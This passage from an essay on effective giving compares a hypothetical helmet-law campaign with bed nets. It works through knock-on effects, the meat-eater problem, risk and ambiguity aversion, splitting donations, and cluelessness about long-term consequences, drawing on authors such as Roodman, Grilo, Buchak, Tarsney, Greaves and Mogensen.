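In other cases, radical groups have hurt moderates. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found that radical groups can help or hurt moderates and are more likely to hurt them if they use violence. A researcher at the university thinks Germany's Last Generation, which also blocked roads, probably harmed its cause. Although this is a judgement rather than a measurement, it is a reason not to assume that a tactic that helped moderates in Britain will help them elsewhere.

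### Effects on other places and later campaigns

Substitution happens when people replace whatever a campaign discourages with something else. The people in the red-meat trials, for example, may have switched to chicken, which would mean more birds on farms. *The Meat Eater Problem* (Plant, 2022) cites an estimate that chickens account for over 80 per cent of the total time American land animals spend on farms. How much chicken people eat in place of beef is still a guess.

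Harm can also move to another place. The last American horse slaughterhouses closed in 2007 under pressure from campaigners and lawmakers. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that about as many American horses were going to slaughter as before, but in Canada and Mexico and after longer journeys. Investigators could count the horses on both sides of the border, but few campaigns have effects so easy to trace.

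Countries may imitate each other's laws, which would make a first victory worth more than the lives it saves at home. Imitation among activists is easy to document. Social Change Lab lists several groups that took up disruptive climate protest after Extinction Rebellion began in 2018, including some in Germany and Australia. It is harder to show that one country copied another's law, since neighbours may pass similar laws because they have the same problem. If the helmet campaigners claim that other countries will follow, the donor should ask which officials there are waiting to see what happens.

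Finally, a campaign can leave its movement stronger or weaker. Good weather at the first Tea Party rallies led to stronger local groups, which is one of the better-measured knock-on effects of protest. There is poorer evidence that campaigns weaken their movements. British courts sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to four or five years in prison in 2024, and the group gave up disruptive protest the next year. But it said it was stopping because it had won a ban on new oil and gas licences, so it's hard to tell how much the sentences mattered.

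### How saving lives affects population and meat consumption

Direct service also has knock-on effects, including on population. In *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility*, Roodman (2014) reviewed the evidence on whether parents have fewer children when more of them survive. Where women have about two children on average, saving one child leads parents to have nearly one fewer, so the population hardly changes. In places such as Niger and Mali, where couples seem to limit births very little, saving a child prevents only a third to a half of a birth, mainly because a mother whose baby survives keeps breastfeeding, which delays her next pregnancy. If the donor's bed nets saved 200 young children in such a place, the population would grow by roughly 100 to 134 in the short term.

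These ratios are Roodman's best reading of evidence that he calls "fragmentary and suspect". Between the early 1950s and the late 2000s, the average woman in a developing country went from having 6.1 children to 2.7, and from losing 1.8 of them to losing 0.2. That is about two fewer births for each fewer death, but changes in incomes, schooling and access to contraception over the same period would have lowered birth rates anyway, so fewer child deaths can't explain the whole decline. GiveWell also points out that faster population growth need not lower living standards, so a larger population is not necessarily harmful.

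The more troubling argument is that saving people's lives or raising their incomes increases animal suffering, because people who survive eat meat, and they eat more of it as they get richer. According to *Poor meat eater problem*, the average person in China ate about 30 pounds of meat a year in the early 1980s and 140 pounds in the 2010s. *Meat eater problem* gives an estimate that an extra $1,000 a year for a fairly poor person causes between 1 and 190 days of animal suffering. A donor can learn little from such a wide range except that the effect exists.

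Plant argues that the harm to animals could outweigh the benefit of saving a stranger's life. American farms raise about nine billion chickens a year, whose lives add up to 1.44 billion years, or about five chicken-years per American per year. If the average chicken on a factory farm is as unhappy as the average person is happy, a meat eater causes unhappiness equal to five times his or her own happiness. Someone could avoid this conclusion by holding that people are more than five times as happy as the chickens are unhappy, or by discounting the chickens' welfare by more than 80 per cent. Plant doesn't claim to have settled the matter, but he argues that people who already oppose factory farming because of the suffering can't dismiss the problem, since they have made a similar comparison.

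Plant's figure comes from American diets, and poor people eat much less meat. Grilo (2024), in *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants*, made the calculation for other countries and added farmed fish and shrimp. Grilo estimates that the suffering the average Nigerian causes farmed animals is 2.3 times as large as that person's own happiness. The ratio is 5.2 in India, 34.6 in China and 15.5 worldwide. Shrimp account for about half of the suffering in the Nigerian estimate. The Nigerian ratio falls to 1.12 if shrimp feel nothing and rises to 45 at the high end of Grilo's range for how much they feel. The people GiveWell's charities help are poorer than the average Nigerian. Grilo agrees that they eat fewer animals but thinks they are also less happy, so the ratio might not change much.

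A GiveWell employee, speaking personally, replied that he would reject any view of animals' importance that implied saving children was bad. Another commenter called this motivated reasoning. His reply won't persuade anyone who already values chickens more highly, but it does make clear that the disagreement is about how much a chicken's suffering counts, which research on Nigerian diets can't settle.

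A commenter in *How do you deal with the meat eater problem* argued, more practically, that a health donation harms animals mainly because the money doesn't go to an animal charity. Grilo estimates that the best animal charities do over 100 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's. On that estimate, even if harm to animals cancelled the whole benefit of a health grant, a donor could make up for it by giving those charities an extra 1 per cent of the grant or less. Anyone who cares enough about chickens to find the meat-eater argument convincing should also find animal charities very good value, so the argument is a better reason to fund them than to let children die of malaria.

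In 2025 Grilo reached nearly the opposite conclusion by counting smaller animals. People need farmland, and farmland contains fewer insects, mites and microscopic worms than the land it replaces. *Saving human lives cheaply is the most cost-effective way* (2025) estimates that each dollar given to GiveWell's top charities prevents 539 million years of life among these animals. If those lives are bad, preventing them is a benefit, and on Grilo's preferred assumptions it is about 610,000 times as large as the benefit to people. But Grilo could easily imagine that the worms have good lives, in which case the same donations would do enormous harm. A donor who followed these calculations would already have changed their mind once, and a new finding about worms could change it again.

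### Whether unknown effects cancel out

One way to avoid this is to assume the effects nobody can estimate are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out. Brian Tomasik, a researcher who writes about reducing suffering, argues against this assumption in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), using an imaginary conversation with his younger self about seat belts.

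The younger Tomasik says that seat belts are good because they prevent deaths and everything else cancels out. The older one points out that the survivors will eat thousands of chickens and fish, and the younger one decides that seat belts are bad. But safer cars lead to more driving and more car parks, which leave less room for wild animals with short and painful lives, so perhaps seat belts are good. More driving also means more greenhouse gases, which could make the world less stable, so perhaps they are bad. At each step the younger Tomasik counts the effect he has just heard about and assumes that the rest cancel out, so his verdict depends entirely on when he stops.

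Tomasik is right that ignorance of an effect doesn't make it zero, but zero is a sensible average for some effects. A motorcyclist who survives might have a grandchild who cures a disease or one who starts a war, and the donor has no reason to expect one more than the other. The donor does know the direction of some other effects, such as opposition from riders. The donor should estimate these, however roughly, and leave out only effects with no known direction. The omitted effects still make the outcome more uncertain, even if they average zero.

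Tomasik also suggests using the effects people have already discovered to learn about the undiscovered ones. In his example, a boy called Andrew keeps changing his mind about giving blood. Andrew's five discoveries after his first impression score 3, –5, –2, 10 and –1, where a positive score favours giving. The average is 1 with a standard error of 2.6, so it is almost no help in predicting the next discovery. Andrew could be more confident if he had a hundred scores, or if nearly all of them pointed the same way. The method is weak because somebody has to make up the scores. The effects people have noticed also aren't a random sample, because people look hardest for the ones that interest them.

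### Counting effects for both options

Many knock-on effects matter less to the helmet donor than they first seem to, because both options save lives. Suppose harm to animals cancels half the benefit of every life saved. The campaign is then worth 112.5 deaths prevented and bed nets 100, so the campaign is still ahead by the same proportion. If the donor applied the deduction only to bed nets, the campaign would win by 225 to 100. If the donor applied it only to the campaign, bed nets would win by 200 to 112.5. Someone can therefore make either option look much better just by investigating the other's side effects more thoroughly.

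A comparison can easily count the side effects of one option and miss those of the other. Critics of charity say that free clinics let governments neglect their duties, and critics of campaigns warn of backlash, but neither group has much reason to look into the side effects of the work it prefers. A donor should check both options against the same list of effects.

The effects will differ somewhat. Bed nets mostly save young children, whose parents may then have fewer babies, while a helmet law mostly saves adults, who may earn and eat more. The donor needs to estimate only this difference, which is usually smaller than either option's total effect. But if the harm per life saved exceeded the benefit, both options would be bad, and the donor should fund something else.

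### The break-even probability

A donor can't list every consequence of a helmet law, but needs only the ones that could change the decision. The donor can write down any effect that might make the campaign worse than direct service, or worse than doing nothing, and then set an upper limit on each. Some riders, for example, might buy flimsy helmets and ride faster because they feel safe. If the donor is confident that this would undo at most 5 per cent of the benefit, the campaign would prevent at most about 11 fewer deaths. That can't erase a lead of 25 by itself, but three such effects together could.

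For a large effect that may or may not happen, the donor can calculate the probability at which it would cancel the campaign's lead:

break-even probability = campaign's lead ÷ deaths the effect would cause

Suppose a backlash delays the helmet law by three years. On the donor's earlier figures, the delay would lead to 3 × 1,000 × 0.50 = 1,500 deaths. On the first estimate of 500 deaths prevented, the campaign would prevent 300 more deaths than direct service, so a 20 per cent chance of backlash (300 ÷ 1,500) would cancel its lead. On the corrected estimate, the lead is only 25 deaths, and a chance of under 2 per cent (25 ÷ 1,500) would cancel it. The table shows the same calculation for shorter and longer delays.

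| Delay that a backlash causes | Deaths | Break-even on the first estimate | Break-even on the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 500 | 60% | 5% |
| 3 years | 1,500 | 20% | 1.7% |
| 5 years | 2,500 | 12% | 1% |

At these probabilities, the campaign does only as much good as direct service. It would do more harm than good overall only if the chance of a three-year delay were above about 15 per cent.

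The corrected figures may be too strict, because the donor's prior may already account for some of the backlash. That prior implies that about three campaigns in ten do net harm. A donor who had such failures in mind when setting it should subtract the backlash from the first estimate and then shrink the result. Shrinkage then reduces the deduction too, which raises the break-even probability for a three-year delay to about 5 per cent.

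Good knock-on effects belong in the calculation too. The corrected estimate of 225 deaths prevented is equivalent to a 9 per cent chance of bringing the law forward by five years. Suppose such a win had a one-in-three chance of getting a neighbouring country of the same size to act two years sooner. That would add 0.09 × 1/3 × 1,000, or 30 deaths prevented, which would offset a 2 per cent risk of the three-year delay.

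On the first estimate, a donor who had talked to a few legislators could probably judge whether the risk of a long delay was above or below 20 per cent. On the corrected estimate, the donor would have to tell a 1 per cent risk from a 6 per cent one, and nothing in the research on backlash makes that possible for a helmet bill in a country where nobody has tried to pass one.

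## Deciding how much risk and ambiguity to accept

The corrected estimate of 225 deaths prevented amounts to a 9 per cent chance that the helmet campaign prevents 2,500 deaths and a 91 per cent chance that it prevents none. Bed nets would prevent 200. The campaign has the higher expected value, but many people would still choose the nets. Whether they would be right depends on how much risk a donor should accept with other people's lives, and on how far the donor can trust the 9 per cent.

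### Accepting that most grants may fail

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths with one that has a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and would otherwise accomplish nothing. The organisation considers the two equally promising, because both prevent 500 deaths in expectation.

Open Philanthropy's "Hits-based Giving" argues that great philanthropic successes have often come from unconventional bets. Its examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving about a billion lives. It adds that private funders can risk failure because they don't answer to voters or shareholders, and that ideas with strong evidence and obvious appeal probably have enough money already.

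The historical argument is weak, because researchers who look for the causes of great successes will find bold bets whether or not bold bets usually succeed. They would also need to count the bold bets that failed. The argument about neglect is better, but it has exceptions. For example, the evidence for bed nets is strong, yet GiveWell can still find places that lack the money for them.

Making many grants reduces the risk, but only slowly. If a foundation funded ten campaigns like the helmet one, each with an independent 9 per cent chance of success, there would be a 39 per cent chance that none succeeded. With 100 campaigns, the foundation would have about a 55 per cent chance of preventing more deaths than it could with nets and a 31 per cent chance of preventing fewer. Because the campaigns are only slightly better on average, bad luck can outweigh their advantage even over many grants.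 Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to choose the highest expected value every time, once they think about a long series of decisions. The series has to be very long when the options are as close in expected value as these campaigns and nets.

Coefficient Giving sometimes prefers the safer grant because it suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and because failed bets can do harm. Neither is a reason to dislike risk itself, since both can be included in the expected value. The helmet donor has already allowed for optimism by cutting the estimate from 500 deaths to 225, and would be counting it twice by marking the campaign down again for being risky. The expected value should also include the harm that failure could do, such as a bungled campaign setting the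 policy back.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Economists usually explain caution by saying that each extra unit of something is worth less than the one before. A person with $1 million gains little from another $1,000, so they may sensibly refuse a fair bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that the standard theory allows moral value to be treated the same way. A donor could, for instance, value a result at the square root of the number of deaths prevented. The campaign would then score 0.09 × √2,500 = 4.5, as good as preventing about 20 deaths for certain. But this donor would have to believe that the 2,500th rider's life matters much less than the first rider's, which is hard to defend.

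The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory of risk aversion that avoids this. Every death counts the same, but the donor gives more weight to what happens if things go badly. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, applies it to donations. The donor lists the possible outcomes from worst to best, starts with the value of the worst, and adds each improvement on it multiplied by a weight. The weight depends on the probability of doing at least that well. For a donor who maximises expected value, the weight is simply the probability. For a risk-averse one it is lower, and a common example is the probability squared:

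campaign = 0 + 0.09² × 2,500 ≈ 20

bed nets = 200

So this donor would rather prevent 21 deaths for certain than take the campaign's chance of preventing 2,500. A much less cautious donor could also choose the nets, because raising the probability to the power of 1.05 instead of 2 already makes the two options equal.

The nets are also less certain than the example assumes. If they were equally likely to prevent 100 deaths or 300, their score would be 100 + 0.5² × 200 = 150, still far above the campaign's 20. Any chance of harm, however, would lower the campaign's score sharply. If it had a 2 per cent chance of causing a backlash that led to 1,500 deaths, its expected value would fall to 195 deaths prevented, but its risk-weighted score would fall to about –39, so the donor would refuse to run the campaign even if it cost nothing.

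Buchak holds that there is no single rational way to weigh good outcomes against bad ones. Her critics reply that unequal weights lead to inconsistent choices. Suppose a donor squares probabilities and can either prevent 200 deaths for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of preventing 600. The gamble scores 150, so the donor chooses the safe option. Now suppose someone first tosses a coin. On heads, another foundation prevents 600 deaths and the donor's choice has no effect. On tails, the donor faces the original choice. The safe option now scores 300 and the gamble about 338, so the donor switches to the gamble, even though the choice matters only on tails, where the donor prefers the safe option. This violates the sure-thing principle, under which an option that is right whether or not some event happens is also right when one doesn't know if it will happen. Buchak accepts the violation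 because she thinks a person may care about the overall spread of an option's outcomes.

Donors also have to decide whose caution should count. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, accepts that people may be cautious with their own lives but argues that they should maximise expected welfare when choosing for others. Buchak leaves open whether donors should use their own attitude to risk, that of the people they want to help, or some objective standard. In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) linked the question to fairness, arguing that taking a risk for another person is closely related to sharing benefits and burdens between people. None of these answers gives the helmet donor a figure for how much risk to accept. Nobody has asked the riders or the families who would get nets about their attitudes to risk, which may differ.

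### Risk to the donor and risk to the world

The score of 20 measures only what the donor achieves. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that people often confuse disliking the chance that they themselves will make no difference with disliking the chance that the world will turn out badly. They argue that a benevolent person should care about how the world turns out.

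They use an example to show how the two can conflict. A coin flip determines the state of the world. If the donor does nothing, the world contains 10 units of good on heads and none on tails. One project adds 10 units either way. The other adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails.

| | World on heads | World on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Steady project | 20 | 10 |
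| Risky project | 10 | Slightly more than 20 |

The steady project gives the world an even chance of containing 10 or 20 units. The risky one gives it an even chance of containing 10 or slightly more than 20, which is better. But a donor who hates achieving nothing will choose the steady project, as long as the extra amount is small.

Cautious donors can also do worse as a group than if they had all taken risks. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will work. If both are averse to making no difference, they choose the safe projects and together save four lives but do some harm. Had both chosen the risky projects, they would certainly have saved four lives and done no harm.

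Greaves and colleagues don't claim that wanting to make a difference is wrong. Someone might want to make one because it makes life more meaningful. They also concede that the argument from Rio and Renzo is not "entirely watertight", since one could insist that benevolent people sometimes get in each other's way. The coin example is harder to answer because it involves only one donor and no disagreement about what is good.

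The distinction matters a great deal to the helmet donor. Without the campaign, the legislature has a 30 per cent chance of passing the law, and the campaign raises that to 39 per cent. A donor who cares about the world counts the 2,500 deaths the law would prevent, no matter who gets it passed. Funding nets therefore prevents 200 deaths for certain and leaves a 30 per cent chance of preventing another 2,500, while funding the campaign gives a 39 per cent chance of preventing 2,500. The table shows the scores for a donor who squares probabilities, both in this case and in a country where the law starts with a 60 per cent chance.

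| What the donor counts | Bed nets | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Only deaths the donor prevents | 200 | 20 |
| All deaths prevented, law 30% likely anyway | 425 | 380 |
| All deaths prevented, law 60% likely anyway | 1,100 | 1,190 |

The donor is equally risk-averse in every row, but the nets' tenfold lead shrinks to about a tenth and then disappears. When the law will probably pass anyway, a cautious person worries that it will fail, and the campaign works like insurance against that failure. Buchak finds the same pattern when she compares programmes with equal expected value. A risk-averse person who looks at the world as a whole ranks insurance against a disaster first, a steady benefit second, and a better chance of some unlikely triumph last.

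Tarsney (2019) goes further in *Exceeding Expectations*, using a principle that holds in nearly every theory of choice, including Buchak's. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of good and more likely to reach some levels. Taken alone, neither of the helmet donor's options dominates, because the nets are more likely to prevent at least 200 deaths and the campaign is more likely to prevent at least 2,500. But the donor is very uncertain how much good the rest of the world contains, and Tarsney proves that enough of this background uncertainty can make the option with the higher expected value dominant.

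To see why, the donor can pick any total amount of good that the world might reach. The nets get the world to that total if it would otherwise fall short by less than 200 lives. The campaign does so if the shortfall is less than 2,500 lives and the campaign succeeds. If the donor has almost no idea what the total would be without the donation, a shortfall of up to 2,500 is about 12.5 times as likely as one of up to 200. Multiplying 12.5 by the campaign's 9 per cent chance of success gives 1.125, so whichever total the donor picks, the campaign is about an eighth more likely than the nets to get the world there.

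Tarsney's own example is a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. By expected value, it beats doing nothing if the chance of saving two lives is above 25 per cent. If the donor is 95 per cent sure that the value of everything else lies within 500 lives of a central figure, the gamble dominates doing nothing once that chance reaches 25.2 per cent. With the same kind of distribution, the helmet campaign dominates the nets once the 95 per cent range extends about 29,000 lives either side of the centre. Anyone's uncertainty about the total value of the world is far greater than that.

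The result is weaker for gambles with a very small chance of a very large benefit. If Tarsney's gamble offers 2,000 lives instead of two, the chance needed for dominance is about 12 times the chance at which its expected value becomes positive. A donor may therefore still turn down a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous benefit, but a 9 per cent chance is far larger than that.

Tarsney also assumes that the background has nothing to do with the choice. That isn't quite true here, because the campaign helps only if the legislature would not have acted anyway. That link matters little if the rest of the donor's uncertainty is large enough. His assumption that the donor knows the probabilities is a bigger problem. If the campaign's true chance of success is 7 per cent, it prevents 175 deaths on average and can't dominate anything that prevents 200. For donors who care about the world, then,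 the size of the risk is a poor reason to reject the campaign, and doubt about the 9 per cent estimate is a better one.

### When the evidence doesn't fix the probabilities

Stein (2023), in *When We Don't Know What We Owe*, complains that effective altruists oversimplify uncertainty, and separates ordinary risk from uncertainty about the risks themselves. Ellsberg's urns show that people treat the two differently. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People prefer to bet on the 50–50 urn whether red or black wins. Preferring it when red wins would make sense if they thought the unknown urn held fewer than 50 red balls, but then it would hold more than 50 black balls, and they should choose it when black wins. No single estimate of the mix explains both choices.

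Such a person can use a set of probabilities containing every value consistent with the evidence, instead of a single estimate. For the unknown urn, the set might include every chance of drawing black from 40 to 60 per cent.

The helmet donor could do the same. Suppose that if the country's politics make the law winnable, the campaign has an 18 per cent chance of success and prevents 450 deaths on average, and that otherwise it prevents none. After talking to legislators and looking at similar bills, the donor can only put the chance that the law is winnable between 25 and 75 per cent. The campaign would then prevent between 113 and 338 deaths on average, and the right choice depends on how the donor deals with that range.

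| How the donor decides | Bed nets | Campaign | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, using the midpoint of 50% | 200 | 225 | Campaign |
| Worst case only | 200 | 113 | Bed nets |
| Three-quarters weight on the worst case, one quarter on the best | 200 | 169 | Bed nets |
| Maximality | 200 | 113 to 338 | Either |

The best argument for using a single number is that the donor can't really avoid one. The campaign beats the nets if the chance that the law is winnable is above about 44 per cent, so anyone who funds it is in effect betting that the chance is at least that high. But the evidence doesn't favour 50 per cent over 40, so a donor who picks 50 because it is the midpoint is letting an arbitrary number decide between the campaign and the nets.

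Judging by the worst case avoids this but depends just as much on which chances the donor counts as plausible. If the lowest plausible chance were 45 per cent instead of 25, the campaign's worst case would be 203 deaths prevented, and it would be the better choice. The donor also has to apply the rule to both options. GiveWell's reviews of its own grants suggested that the 200 deaths prevented by the nets could easily be 100 or 400. If 100 is the nets' worst case, the campaign's 113 is better, so a donor who treats only the campaign as ambiguous is being more inconsistent than cautious. The third row of the table is a compromise between the best and worst cases, which Buchak uses to represent different degrees of ambiguity aversion. With the nets fixed at 200, the campaign is the better choice if the donor puts at least 39 per cent of the weight on the best case.

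Maximality is the rule that an option is permitted unless another option is better at every probability in the set. The nets are better at 25 per cent and the campaign is better at 75, so the donor may choose either. If the range were 50 to 75 per cent, the donor would have to choose the campaign, and if it were 25 to 40 per cent, the nets, because that option would be better throughout the range.

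Maximality reflects the uncertainty in the evidence, but it doesn't tell a donor what to do. It can also lead to a worse result over several decisions. Someone who planned to prevent 200 deaths with nets could switch to the campaign, and then to a worse net programme that prevents 190. Maximality permits each switch, yet the donor ends up preventing ten fewer deaths than originally planned. The donor can avoid this by taking into account the options already turned down, but that rule isn't part of maximality. The ranges also get wider as consequences get more distant, so maximality may permit almost anything when the effects are in the far future.

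Some philosophers think ambiguity is bad for the people who face it. Jabarian (2019), in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, describes an argument by Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve about a patient, Ann, who will go blind without treatment. One treatment has a known 50 per cent chance of curing her. The other is new, and its chance of success is unknown. Rowe and Voorhoeve hold that the doctor should choose the first, because unknown odds make Ann's prospects worse even though the possible results are the same.

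Jabarian objects with a version of Ellsberg's urns. Suppose Ann needs two doses, and her treatment works only if two balls drawn from an urn, with the first put back before the second draw, are the same colour. With the 50–50 urn, the chance of a match is 50 per cent. With the unknown urn, it is at least 50 per cent, whatever the mix. If 70 per cent of the balls are red, for example, the chance is 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent. A doctor who avoids the unknown urn because it is ambiguous therefore gives Ann an equal or worse chance of a cure. This is a good objection to treating ambiguity as bad in itself. It is a weaker objection to a donor who works out the worst case for the whole plan, because the unknown urn's worst case is also 50 per cent.

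Greaves and colleagues extend their criticism to ambiguity. Imagine two donors who can each bet on an urn with equal numbers of black and red balls or on one with an unknown mix. One donor wins if a black ball is drawn, and the other wins if a red one is. A win on the 50–50 urn saves ten lives, and a win on the unknown urn saves slightly more. If both choose the unknown urn, exactly one of them will win, so together they are certain to save the larger number. But if each dislikes ambiguity about their own results, both will choose the 50–50 urn and save fewer lives. Here too, the donors go wrong because each considers only their own results.

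### Splitting the money

A donor who can't decide might compromise by giving $500,000 to each option. If half the money buys half the chance of success, the split prevents 212.5 deaths in expectation, compared with 225 if the campaign gets everything. A donor who squares probabilities would score the split at about 105, well below the 200 for nets alone. In the worst case for the campaign, the split prevents about 156 deaths, again fewer than nets alone. Under each of these rules, giving all the money to one of the options is better than splitting it.

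Splitting the money becomes attractive if the first dollars do more than the later ones. If the first $500,000 bought six of the campaign's nine percentage points, the split would prevent 150 + 100 = 250 deaths, more than either option alone. If the campaign needed the full $1 million to keep lobbyists employed until the vote, half the money might achieve nothing, and the split would prevent only 100 deaths. The donor should therefore ask the campaigners what they would do with half the money before thinking about attitudes to risk.

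Splitting can also reduce risk when both options are gambles. Buchak imagines a donor with $200 and two charities, each of which will turn out to do either one or two units of good per $100. If the chances are even, any division of the money does three units of good on average. For a donor who squares probabilities, giving everything to one charity scores 2.5, and giving half to each scores about 2.6 if their results are unrelated. If one charity does well exactly when the other does badly, splitting guarantees three units. Splitting can reduce ambiguity too, but only if whatever would make one project's probability of success look lower would make the other's look higher. Nets and the helmet law have no such link. Two lobbying efforts might have one if they targeted different parties before a close election, which could give a cautious donor a reason to fund both.

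Coefficient Giving spreads its money for a different reason. It faces moral and empirical questions that have no clear right answer, such as how much a chicken's suffering counts, so it divides its resources between several broad approaches to doing good, each based on a different worldview. It calls this worldview diversification. A funder that put all its money behind its best guess might spend nothing on animals, or nothing on people.

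Davis (2025), in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, argues more broadly for this kind of humility. Davis runs Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to compare different ways of doing good. He entered one set of beliefs about ethics into its software and tried several methods of turning them into a budget. Depending on the method, any one of global health, animal welfare or preventing global catastrophes could receive at least 75 per cent of the money. Adding a pest-control project to the original nine projects substantially changed the budget produced by a method that awards points by rank. Small amounts of risk aversion also changed the results, usually in favour of global health and animals.

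Davis concludes that nobody should be confident that any one intervention is best, and he takes this as evidence for diversifying, though he leaves the full argument for another time. But being unsure which option is best doesn't by itself justify funding several. The helmet donor is very unsure and, on the first set of figures, would still do better by choosing one. Someone who wants to spread money across worldviews needs a further reason, such as diminishing returns or the belief that each worldview deserves a fair share. Davis's argument is also weaker for the helmet donor than for Coefficient Giving, because both of the donor's options save human lives within a few years and most of the disagreement over which is better is about facts.

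Small donors also can't do much to balance effective altruists' overall set of bets by dividing their own money. GiveWell directed $427 million in a single year, so moving $1 million from nets to a campaign changes the overall mix by about a quarter of 1 per cent. Snowden concludes that in simple cases donors do the most good by giving to one charity, though he allows that there may be reasons to support more in real cases. Buchak adds that if everyone else is already funding one option, even a risk-averse donor should put everything into the other, because this hedges the group's bet. Because so much money already goes to nets, this argument favours the helmet campaign, unless other funders have reasoned the same way and already filled its budget.

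## What to do when total consequences cannot be compared

The donor's estimates, 225 deaths prevented by the campaign and 200 by the nets, cover only the next few years. The people either option saves will work, vote and have children, who will have children of their own. If the donor cares equally about everyone affected, those later consequences count too, and together they probably matter far more than a difference of 25 deaths. Some philosophers conclude that the donor faces "cluelessness", meaning that the donor can't say whether the campaign's total consequences would be better than those of the nets, worse, or exactly as good.

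### Chance effects and conflicting evidence

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that if an action's value depends on its consequences, it depends on all of them, and nearly all lie in a future that nobody can foresee. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) illustrates this with a story about the music director of the cathedral in Passau, Germany, who told his successor that as a boy he had saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, a plainly good deed made millions of deaths possible. So did every earlier event that put the rescuer on the riverbank, including his parents' first meeting.

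The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the consequences of trivial actions reach just as far. Someone who helps an old woman across the road delays both of them by a few seconds. They then get in the way of different people on the pavement, who delay others in turn. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child and its descendants do is a consequence of helping the woman cross.

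Greaves argues that these effects cannot be dismissed on the grounds that they fade or cancel out. The number of people whose existence depends on the road crossing grows with each generation. The good and bad effects are also unlikely to balance, because the sum of many random effects tends to move further from zero as more are added. Someone who tosses a coin and steps forward for heads and back for tails will on average be about 8 steps from the start after 100 tosses, and about 80 after 10,000. The sum of the effects will therefore almost certainly outweigh the benefit to the old woman, and nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping her will turn out for the best.

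Greaves thinks this doesn't matter for most decisions. A person choosing what to do needs expected values, and there is no more reason to expect a tyrant's birth from helping the woman than from walking past her. If it is equally likely either way, it adds nothing to the difference in expected value. The same is true of every other effect of this kind, so the decision depends only on the foreseeable effects.

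Lenman had objected to this reasoning because it relies on the principle of indifference, under which people assign equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no evidence favouring any of them. The principle can produce contradictory probabilities. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf, the chance that its cover is red seems to be one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are red and nine other colours. Greaves agrees that the principle needs to be restricted somehow, but thinks it is much less troublesome than Lenman supposed. Without the principle, there would be nothing wrong with being 90 per cent sure that helping the woman leads to the tyrant, while admitting to having no reason to think so.

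Greaves calls such cases simple. In complex cases the donor does have evidence about the later effects, but it conflicts and nobody knows how to weigh it. There are reasons to think that bed nets increase the population and reasons to think that they reduce it, as well as arguments for and against wanting a larger population. These considerations differ in kind and rest on different evidence, so the donor can't treat them as symmetrical and give them equal weight.

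Adding a small benefit to one option helps to tell the cases apart. If two options differed only in chance effects like those of the road crossing, one extra life saved would settle the choice. It would hardly settle a choice that also depended on the effects of population growth over several centuries. The helmet donor faces both kinds of uncertainty. The donor can leave out what a rider's descendants happen to do. But the two options may also affect population, public finances and politics differently, and the donor has some evidence about each of these effects without knowing what they add up to.

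### Make-A-Wish or malaria nets

Mogensen applies this to a comparison that effective altruists regard as easy. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends an average of about $7,500 to grant a wish to a critically ill child in the United States. In 2013 it arranged for Miles Scott, who had finished treatment for leukaemia, to spend a day as Batman's sidekick, and thousands lined the streets of San Francisco to cheer him. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets, saved a young child's life for about $4,500. Singer uses this contrast to explain effective altruism, whose followers, he writes, recognise that a child's survival matters more than a granted wish.

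Mogensen doesn't dispute the figures, but argues that they cover only a small part of what the two donations do, and that the evidence about the rest is too thin and conflicting to support exact probabilities. He therefore represents the donor's beliefs as a set of probability assignments and applies maximality, which forbids an option only if some other option is better on every assignment in the set. On some reasonable assignments, the nets do so much indirect harm that granting wishes does more good, while on others the nets do more good. A donor who wants only to do the most good, and who considers all consequences, may give to either.

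*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives illustrative numbers for the case. In this case, the future is much worse if natural resources run out, which may or may not happen after either donation.

| | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future if resources run out | Future if they last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria donation | 10 | 0 | –100 | 50 |
| Wish donation | 0 | 1 | –100 | 50 |

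After the wish donation, the chance that resources run out is 30 per cent. After the malaria donation it could be anything from 30 to 80 per cent, because the population may grow. The expected values are:

wish donation = 1 + 0.3 × (–100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6

malaria donation, at 30 per cent = 10 + 0.3 × (–100) + 0.7 × 50 = 15

malaria donation, at 80 per cent = 10 + 0.8 × (–100) + 0.2 × 50 = –60

The malaria donation is better if the chance of running out is below 36 per cent, and worse if it is higher. Since the evidence is consistent with either, maximality permits both donations. The example is one-sided, because nets can make the future worse but not better, and Kollin and colleagues attach no importance to the particular numbers. The example works with any range of effects on the future wide enough to outweigh the nine-point difference between saving a life and granting a wish.

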